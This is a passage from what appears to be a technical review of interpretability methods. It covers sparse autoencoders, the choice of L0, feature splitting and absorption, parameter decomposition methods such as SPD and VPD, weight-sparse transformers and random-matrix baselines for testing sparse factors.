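A smaller case, adapted from their proof, shows why this happens. Feature f₁ occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with f₂ on another 40%, always with strength 1. The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE may use only one direction per input:

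| Dictionary | Squared error when f₁ is alone | Squared error when both occur | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| f₁ and the sum f₁ + f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong dictionary fits perfectly, although it has no direction for f₂. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum, so training will move away from it.

In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 learned wrong directions and reached an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and such a plot would rank the correct dictionary below the wrong one. Better fit also accompanied worse factors in the deflation methods that Camacho and colleagues tested. *Measuring Feature Sparsity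 in Language Models* (2023) reported that sparse combinations of directions can model real activations accurately. However, wrong directions could do so too.

Too high an L0 also caused mixing but did less damage than too low an L0. Many directions were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every direction was affected at 5. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

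### Choosing how many features are active

Nobody knows the true L0 in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many directions contain some of the same feature, they will be more similar to one another than they should be. They propose measuring this similarity as the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions. In the 50-feature test, this average was lowest at the true L0.

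They then trained SAEs with 32,768 directions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values. In both models, the measure rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that test how well a few SAE features can predict a labelled property of the text. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their features may be mixtures.

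The evidence for 200 as the right value is weaker than the evidence against much lower ones. For one layer of Gemma, the measure was nearly flat over a wide range that included its lowest point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it alongside other tests, mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. A low score doesn't show that the directions are correct, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles and would score low too.

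There may not be a single right L0 either. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma, some features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that this L0 was too low for some features and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each feature, held up better at high L0. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When an SAE had only 25 directions for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 was around 7.6 instead of 11, and some mixing remained even then. L0 is therefore partly a property of the SAE, so we can't read it as the number of concepts the network uses at once.

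### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, larger SAEs tend to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones. A feature for mathematics, for example, may be replaced by separate features for geometry and topology. In feature absorption, a broad feature survives but unexpectedly fails to activate on some of the inputs it seems to cover. A feature for words starting with "s", for example, may not activate on "short", which has its own feature. Either pattern could reflect how a network organises its concepts.

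Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the L1 loss produces both patterns whatever the network does. The argument starts from conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, because otherwise a small change to the coefficients would lower the loss. For two features that are sometimes inactive together, with an angle θ between their directions, the condition amounts to

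```
largest strength of feature 2 while feature 1 is off
        ≥  (1 − cos θ) × average strength of feature 2
```

and the same with the two features exchanged. Features that occur independently of each other meet it easily, because each one is sometimes strong while the other is off. Now let feature 1 be "dog" and feature 2 be "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador feature is always zero when the dog feature is off. The left side is then zero, and the condition holds only if cos θ is 1, which means that both features have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both as separate features.

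Suppose the network represents a labrador as a dog direction plus a labrador direction at right angles, each with strength 1. Using both features gives an L1 penalty of 2, while a single feature halfway between them describes the same activation with a penalty of 1.41. The SAE lowers the penalty by giving labradors that combined direction and switching the dog feature off for them, which is absorption. If it does this for every breed, no general dog feature remains, and the result is splitting, even though the network may still use one dog direction for all breeds. The same kind of mixture appeared in the two-feature table, where a cap on active features caused it without any L1 penalty.

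Adding more directions makes the problem worse. Whenever two different directions are active on an input, one new direction along their sum can replace them with a smaller penalty. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary is large enough, the best solution has a direction for every distinct ray of data, measured from a central point. The penalty can also split a single variable into two features. This happens when the variable is above its lowest value on more than half of inputs, and the two features have opposite directions, one for high values and one for low. This matches pairs of frequently active, opposite features that other researchers had found in SAEs trained on Gemma 2.

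Dorrell tested the conditions on an L1 SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with web text. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active features, no pair violated them, and neither did any of the sampled sets of up to 100 features. No pair violated them on English Wikipedia either, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Violating pairs also became more common when Dorrell applied the SAE to layers further from layer 8. In one case, a feature for French loan words in English text was active so widely in French that a grammatical feature never occurred without it.

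An SAE that passes the test has solved its own optimisation problem well, but it has not necessarily found the network's features. A failure is a useful warning that the dictionary does not suit the text. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derived them for the L1 loss with ideal coefficients, so they don't automatically apply to TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

### Comparisons with PCA and ICA

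The best early argument for the penalty was that it gave more interpretable features than methods without one. Cunningham and colleagues showed GPT-4 text on which a direction was active and had it describe the direction. A language model then used the description to predict the direction's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers of a small model, Pythia-70M, SAE features scored far higher than principal components, ICA axes, random directions and single residual channels. By layer 4, ICA axes scored about as high, and in the final layer SAE features had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues also ran ICA on less data because it converged slowly.

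Such scores may be higher partly because of the sparsity penalty. A feature that responds only to words beginning with "w" is easy to describe, whether or not the network uses it as a unit, and splitting creates more of these narrow features.

A second experiment by Cunningham and colleagues depends less on descriptions. They gave a larger model, Pythia-410M, sentences from the IOI task and replaced the activity along selected directions with its values from a sentence containing a different name. They needed to replace fewer SAE features than principal components to bring the predictions equally close to those for the second sentence. A dictionary trained without the penalty (α = 0) did not have this advantage, which is fairly direct evidence that the penalty itself helped concentrate the relevant information in fewer directions.

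Neither experiment included sparse PCA, and more recent comparisons have mostly used other baselines. Arora and colleagues found circuits of plain neurons that were about as small as circuits of SAE features. Shafran and colleagues got better steering from sparse groups of neurons than from SAE features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two 2025 evaluations in which SAEs did worse than methods that use labelled data, and they suspect this is partly because L0 was too low. The 2023 results still count against ordinary PCA as a way to find interpretable directions, but they no longer show that a large dictionary with a penalty on activity is the best alternative.

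### Agreement between runs

If an SAE's features depended mainly on its random starting values, two training runs on the same activations would give different dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare two dictionaries by pairing their directions one to one so that the average absolute cosine similarity is as high as possible. They cite earlier work in which standard SAEs trained from different seeds shared as little as 30% of their features. Their own TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of about 0.80 on language model activations, and higher agreement tended to come with more similar descriptions of the paired features.

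The choice of penalty seems to affect agreement. In a synthetic test with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. By a rough calculation, 0.63 is close to chance, since two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6 after pairing. Song and colleagues gave the TopK SAEs the correct numbers of total features and of features active per input, which nobody knows for a language model.

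Random directions would score far lower in the much larger spaces of language models, so 0.80 reflects real agreement. But a cosine similarity of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and an average of 0.80 could combine many near-perfect matches with some complete failures. Nelson and colleagues found a similar average between runs of a standard SAE, although the runs shared fewer than half of their active directions.

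High agreement between runs rules out the random start as the main source of the features, but they could still come from the penalty, because every run minimises the same loss. If the best dictionary under that loss merges "labrador" with "dog", well-trained SAEs will tend to merge them from any starting point. A low L0 also caused this kind of mixing, even in SAEs that started from the correct directions.

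## Do other kinds of sparsity come closer to the network's computation?

Sparse PCA leaves neurons out of a factor, and an SAE leaves most of its features inactive on each input. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split a network's weights into components so that each input needs only a few of them. Weight-sparse training also applies sparsity to the weights, setting most of them to zero while the network is learning.

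### Components that an input does not need

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network, though fully accurate, is needlessly long and built from polysemantic parts. They look instead for simple components that add up to the original weights, most of which are unnecessary on any given input. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in a component that spans many neurons and layers. Deleting that component should leave the output unchanged on text unrelated to the sky.

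The four-neuron layer, with 3s in two blocks and 1s elsewhere, shows what this criterion selects. One exact way to split it is the SVD. Another uses sparse inputs, so that one factor reads inputs 1 and 2 and the other reads inputs 3 and 4. The number of factors needed depends on what the layer receives:

| Inputs that occur | Factors needed, sparse inputs | Factors needed, SVD |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
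| (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

When the input is (1, 1, 0, 0), removing the factor that uses only inputs 3 and 4 doesn't change the output, because both of those inputs are zero. Removing the second SVD factor would change the output from (6, 6, 2, 2) to (4, 4, 4, 4).

Like the SAE penalty, this criterion does not count neurons or channels, so its result is the same in any coordinates. Parameter decomposition can therefore split matrices that connect to the residual stream, where a penalty on channels has little meaning. But the result now depends on the inputs, as the table shows by listing two different splits of the same weights.

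In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), every component has a value for every weight in the network. On each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the k highest-ranked components and adjusts them to reproduce the original output. The loss has three terms:

```
faithfulness   squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components
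minimality     difference between the output of the top k components and the original output
simplicity     Σ σᵖ over the singular values σ of the active components, with p below 1
```

The simplicity term pushes each component towards low rank. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that stores more features than it has dimensions.

### Removing components at random

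APD is impractical for larger networks because each component takes as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) adds that APD works only for a narrow range of settings, requires choosing the right k in advance, and relies on gradients, which often give poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents u·vᵀ. These have the same form as PMD's factors, but SPD doesn't penalize their entries, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank. Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, defined by how far the subcomponent can be scaled down without changing the network's output. If g is 0, the subcomponent can be scaled by any factor from 0 to 1, and if g is 1, it has to stay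 at full strength. Measuring g directly would take too many runs of the network, so SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict it.

During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask m = g + (1 − g)·r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is

```
‖W − Σ u·vᵀ‖²  +  β₁·(output error with masks on all matrices)
               +  β₂·(output error with masks on one matrix at a time)
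               +  β₃·Σ gᵖ
```

Without the last term, g could be 1 everywhere. Random masks are a stricter test than removing everything unimportant at once. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so SPD has to treat both as important.

The penalty applies to g and not to u or v, so it does not shrink the weights as an L1 penalty does. Splitting a needed subcomponent into two smaller copies does not reduce the penalty, because the network then needs both copies.

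Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the one or two specific to an athlete made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence. With so little data, however, training can use most of the subcomponents to build a new circuit that the original model lacks. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing random subsets of layers, so that the decomposition could not rely on all its parts being present.

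### Removing the worst combination

In the largest test so far, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes two main changes to SPD.

Random masks rarely hit on the most damaging combination of removals, so VPD also searches for it. An optimiser adjusts the masks to make the output as wrong as possible, within the limits set by g, and training then reduces that error. The second change is a penalty on subcomponents that many inputs need:

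```
Σ gᵖ · log₂(1 + total of gᵖ over the batch)
```

This penalty separates unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix. It is about 385 for one subcomponent needed at 64 positions, but about 323 in total for two subcomponents that are each needed at 32 of those positions. The ordinary importance penalty is 64 in both cases, so it doesn't favor separating the mechanisms.

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were in use at the end of training, and an average of 205 had nonzero importance at each token position. The table gives the model's loss under different masks, and the share of the original training compute at which the model had reached the same loss:

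| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model almost exactly, but the short description, which uses about 205 subcomponents per position, performs only as well as the model did after 12% of its training.

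Adversarial masks change the output much more. Its KL divergence from the original model's output (0 means identical predictions) was 0.83 when the optimiser had 20 steps to find bad masks, 3.8 with 80 steps and 40 with 320. These masks alter only subcomponents that VPD classified as unimportant, so some combinations of those subcomponents strongly affect the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal under superposition, because inactive mechanisms still add a little noise. If 1,000 of them each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.3 in size, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves about 5. To limit this, the evaluation makes the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of texts. Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled answer to how much robustness is enough, so we can't tell from the figures whether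 the failures at 80 or 320 steps are flaws in the decomposition.

Some individual subcomponents have clear effects. In the second layer's attention, the strongest query subcomponent has weights in all six heads. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, but removing any other query subcomponent did not. A method that treats heads as separate units would have divided this behaviour among them. But the subcomponent was important on 97% of tokens, so sparsity of use contributed little to identifying it.

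Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, and succeeded in making the model complete them as surprised faces. They chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons. However, ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix with a low-rank update gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects when it had 947 examples. With ten examples, fine-tuning had smaller side effects on nearby text but not across the whole dataset.

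### Choices that parameter decomposition brings in

VPD appears to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their capacity. The masks help explain the difference. If VPD made a separate subcomponent for every text, the subcomponents for other texts would still respond to the current text and distort the output whenever the masks left them on.

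The same loss can still favour absorption, as the L1 loss does in SAEs. Take a layer that copies a dog feature and a labrador feature, each on its own channel. Its weight matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Labradors arrive as (1, 1) and other dogs as (1, 0). Two ways to split this matrix exactly are:

```
             reads from    writes to    needed for
separate      (1,  0)       (1, 0)      all dogs
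              (0,  1)       (0, 1)      labradors
merged        (1, −1)       (1, 0)      dogs other than labradors
              (0,  1)       (1, 1)      labradors
```

In the merged version, the first subcomponent reads zero on a labrador, so masking it cannot change the output. Both versions have zero reconstruction error, but labradors need two subcomponents in the unmerged version and only one in the merged one. Minimising the loss therefore selects the merged version, even if the network has separate mechanisms for dogs and labradors. Counting the subcomponents in use would not reveal the merging, because both versions have two.

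Agreement between training runs was also limited. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in a run with a different random seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the output directions and 0.52 for the input directions, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one matrices, it was 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, reached 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, reached 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

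In another test of splitting, a feature counted as split if its output direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with more than one feature in a larger version. By this measure, 57% of features in one transcoder had split, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents in VPD. Even the best match between VPD runs averages below 0.5, so many subcomponents probably have no match above that threshold. This would keep the VPD figure low whether or not they had split.

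The importance values come from a large trained network. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to describe, and at each position it receives later tokens as input, which the model does not. The adversarial masks limit how much these advantages can influence the result, but the decomposition is robust only to weak adversaries. The analyst also sets the strength of the importance penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this is one of the most sensitive settings, because reconstruction collapses if it is too high and too many subcomponents are active if it is too low.

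### Components tied to activation features

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues proposed a method that is easier to apply to large models. Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) takes one weight matrix at a time and pairs each rank-one component with a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained alongside it. The component is on when its feature is active and off otherwise:

```
minimise  ‖Wx − Σ g·u·(vᵀx)‖²  +  λ·(error in rebuilding the activations from the features)
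```

Here g is 1 or 0. The first term compares the components' output directly with the matrix's output, so the training signal does not have to pass through all the later layers.

Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. For the Gemma matrix, they gave a language model four texts on which one component was active and one text from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, which is no better than guessing. VPD's components also overlapped much more in the tokens on which they were active. These results favour ASPD, but VPD's chance-level score may mean that it failed to train properly in this setting. In a similar test on their own four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD about as interpretable as transcoders once they ignored importances below 0.1.

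ASPD gives up two of VPD's safeguards by not requiring its components to add up to the weights or to withstand partial removal. Cao and colleagues tried both requirements but dropped them because the effects were mixed or negative. Without these requirements, the weight components depend heavily on the autoencoder and its limits. Cao and colleagues set the average number of active features to 32, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found signs that SAEs on the same Gemma model learn mixed features when that number is well below 200.

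### Training a network with few connections

The other approach changes the network instead of the analysis. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained on Python code, in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each update, the training procedure keeps only the largest entries of every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the entries at first and gradually reduces the number to the target. A milder limit on activations leaves about one in four nonzero.

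In these models, the residual channels are meaningful coordinates. Rotating the residual stream would make the zero weights nonzero and exceed the limit on nonzero weights, so training has to use the given axes.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target, with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models is based on the number of connections left after pruning.

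The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them.

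A second circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens to determine whether to close a nested list. A longer list should dilute that average and lead to more mistakes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the full, unpruned model did make more mistakes on longer lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's size because it concerns the whole model's behaviour on new inputs.

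The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. However, the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained, and suggests either training sparse models more efficiently or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

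A first attempt to explain a dense model with a sparse one trains the two together with "bridges", which translate between their activations before each attention and MLP layer. The training also teaches the models to reproduce the dense model's output when a run passes through parts of both. The results are preliminary. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels, which brings back a familiar problem, because the sparse model could reach the same activations by a different computation.

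### Explaining one weight at a time

If training removes most connections, perhaps the remaining ones make sense individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests this without choosing a task first. For each sampled weight in the MLP layers, the procedure is:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write 100 short programs, each of which tries to identify those places from the surrounding tokens.
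3. Keep the weight only where a program says it matters, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. This is the recovery.
4. Keep the weight only everywhere else and measure the same thing. This is the inverse.

The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If keeping the weight only at the predicted places reduces that rise to 0.002, the recovery is 0.8. If keeping it everywhere else instead reduces the rise to 0.009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9, so it is 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A program that covers more than half of all tokens does not count.

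| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The second and third models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times as many reliably explained weights. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed in the sparse models. Pythia's fall from 12.0% to 0.4% also shows how easily a description can fit the text used to write it.

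Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model failed the strictest test. A program that passes identifies when a weight matters, but not what the weight contributes. The study supports weight-sparse training better than circuit size does, because the study's results don't depend on pruning a model for a chosen task.

### Small circuits that the full model does not use

A replication in early 2026 tested whether pruned circuits match what a weight-sparse model really does. It used models trained on simple stories and three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of IOI, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. On the first two, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, as in the original work. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Further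 experiments nevertheless gave several reasons to doubt them:

- **A meaningless task.** The pruning had to find a circuit that continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It succeeded with over 95% accuracy and about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real pronoun task.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. In the pronoun circuit, the same head attends equally to every word. It still works because the remaining nodes respond almost only to names.
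- **Changed roles.** One node responded negatively to female names in the circuit but positively to male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.
- **Wrong generalisation.** The IOI prompts used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one. A circuit could therefore answer correctly by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% on such prompts.

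Normalisation is part of the explanation. Removing most nodes shrinks the final activations, and normalisation then scales them up, so a weak signal from a few nodes becomes strong enough to determine the answer. When the scale stayed at its value in the full model, the circuits were much larger.

Unlike the original experiments, these set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The replication's author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. The author also limits the conclusion to the pruning algorithm, since the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile. The results also do not undermine the prediction about long lists, which held in a full model.

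In the discussion that followed, a developer of parameter decomposition reported similar problems when pruning graphs of VPD subcomponents. With enough nodes to choose from, an algorithm can produce almost any output with a small circuit by removing important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The proposed remedy was to remove random or adversarial subsets of the discarded nodes instead of all of them at once. The developer suspected that circuits of ordinary neurons might have the same flaw, but had not checked.

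In Bushnaq and colleagues' VPD example, the model correctly predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u, v". Pruning to the smallest set of subcomponents that still gives this answer left 14, but that circuit failed completely under adversarial removal. For the closing bracket that the model already favours after "u", pruning with adversarial removal left 162 subcomponents. Neither VPD nor weight-sparse training penalises the entries of a factor, but pruning for a circuit favours short lists again in both. The length of the list depends on which removals the circuit has to keep working under.

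## Which tests separate structure in the network from effects of the penalty?

Take a random direction over a few thousand neurons, keep the largest 10% of its entries and set the rest to zero. About 44% of the squared length survives. If the entries come independently from a normal distribution, the calculation is:

```
cut-off t that 10% of entries exceed in absolute value:     t = 1.645
share kept = 0.10 + 2·t·φ(t) = 0.10 + 2 × 1.645 × 0.103 = 0.44
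```

Here φ is the height of the normal curve, and the formula comes from integrating the squared entry over both tails beyond the cut-off. It also gives 8% of the squared length for the largest 1% of entries and 72% for the largest 25%. If an analyst cuts a dense component down to a tenth of its neurons and 44% of its squared length remains, that is therefore not evidence of structure in the network.

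Sparse PCA raises this baseline further because it searches for directions that lose little when their small entries are cut. Suppose an MLP output matrix has 768 rows (channels) and 3,072 columns (neurons), filled with random numbers. Projecting one neuron's axis onto the row space gives a direction with about 768/3,072, or 25%, of its squared length on that neuron, whereas the largest entry of a typical random direction holds less than 0.5%. The other 75% is spread over the remaining neurons as in a random direction, so the largest tenth of the entries holds about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.44, or 58%. Every neuron has such a direction, and a search over the whole row space can find more concentrated ones.

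Statisticians know this effect from projection pursuit, which looks for directions along which a cloud of points has an unusual, non-normal shape. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) explains that every projection of random data looks normal if the points vastly outnumber the dimensions. If they don't, even pure noise has some non-normal projections, though these can depart from normal only to a limited extent. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) cites a 2018 result that some of these projections can resemble shapes chosen in advance. In the matrix above, each neuron's column is a point in 768 dimensions, and there are only four times as many points as dimensions. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor baseline for a sparse factor, and the analyst has to run the same search on matrices that contain no mechanisms instead.

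### Comparison matrices

Different kinds of comparison matrix preserve different properties of the trained matrix. In the table, each column of the matrix represents a neuron.

| Comparison matrix | What it keeps | Explanation ruled out if the trained matrix does better |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | Shape and starting distribution | The method finds such factors in any matrix of this shape |
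| All entries shuffled | Every weight value | A few very large weights are enough |
| A random output direction for each neuron | The length of each neuron's column | A few neurons with large columns are enough |
| Same singular values, random singular vectors | The strength of every SVD factor | A few strong dense factors are enough |

Researchers have used fresh initialisation to test SAEs, but for sparse factors of network weights, all four comparisons are proposals. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) is the closest precedent for the last comparison. It varies a layer's singular vectors and singular values separately, but does so to study training.

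Shuffled weights can have a first factor as strong as the original's. The four-neuron layer has eight 3s and eight 1s, and its best factor with two inputs and two outputs is a block of four 3s. Such a block also appears in 88% of the possible arrangements of the 16 entries, so the strength of the first factor is no evidence of structure. The second factor is more informative, because the two factors together cover all eight 3s in the original layer, which is possible in only 1.4% of the shuffled arrangements.

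Shuffling also makes the neurons' columns more similar in length. The third comparison keeps each column's length and removes only the alignment between the directions in which the neurons write. Rotating each column at random is better than shuffling its entries, because the residual channels are almost arbitrary coordinates.

The last comparison removes only the alignment with the axes. For PMD with a limit on the neurons alone, randomising the output vectors has no effect, so the analyst only needs to multiply the matrix by a random rotation of the neurons. If the sparse factors do as well on the rotated matrix as on the original, the neurons were not special coordinates for that matrix. If they do better on the original, a few neurons with large columns may still be the reason, because the rotation also evens out the column sizes. The analyst therefore needs both of the last two comparisons.

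Work on dense singular vectors suggests where sparse factors are most likely to pass these tests. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared the entries of trained singular vectors with the normal distribution expected of random ones. They could not reject randomness for most vectors, and only those with the largest singular values deviated. Keeping only the largest tenth of a typical singular vector's entries would then preserve about 44% of its squared norm. The type of matrix also matters. *Small Singular Values Matter* finds that the singular values of query matrices in transformers depart further from the random pattern than those of attention-output matrices.

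Comparing with independently drawn random directions would be less reliable than comparing with whole matrices. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) explains that a few learned singular vectors affect all the others, which must be at right angles to them. In the study, adding a low-rank matrix to a random one raised the random vectors' average p-value in a test for normal entries from 0.5 to 0.71, making them look more normal than independent random vectors do.

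### Random networks and random dictionaries

The SAE studies show how much the choice of measure matters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. Some copies had the weights from before training. For others, they redrew each weight matrix at random with the mean and variance of the trained one, sometimes including the embeddings. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the words highlighted in a text had activated the feature.

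For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. A control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained one.

A random network can score well because it passes on the sparse structure of its input. If an input x = Dz is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives WDz, a sparse sum of other directions with the same coefficients. Text already has such structure, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model the spread increased with depth, while features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe even though they don't reflect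 anything the network learned.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made a similar comparison with more measures, using Pythia-1B before and after training. SAEs on the trained model did clearly better at three things:

- letting a few features predict a labelled concept, such as a person's profession (sparse probing);
- letting a classifier stop relying on a misleading cue, such as gender, once a few features were removed;
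- preserving the model's predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations.

The trained model's advantage in descriptions was slight. The random model did better on a fifth measure, which tests whether removing features harms the classifier for one class but not the others. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because classifiers on the random model start with lower accuracy. The same caution applies to sparse probing. A classifier that used the whole activation vector was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so some of the gap in sparse probing existed without an SAE.

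In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. In the first baseline, the SAE's directions (its decoder) stayed at their random starting values. In the second, called "soft-frozen", each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder, which determines what activates each feature, stayed random except for its thresholds. The table gives results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city or person without altering others.

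| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues matches the trained SAE on every measure. They conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predict a feature's activity. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. In 30 comparisons across models and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

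The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that value, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum to 0.95, which still allows 0.31, lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Fixed, uniformly random directions scored 0.56. The limited movement allowed during training therefore seems to account for much of the baseline's score.

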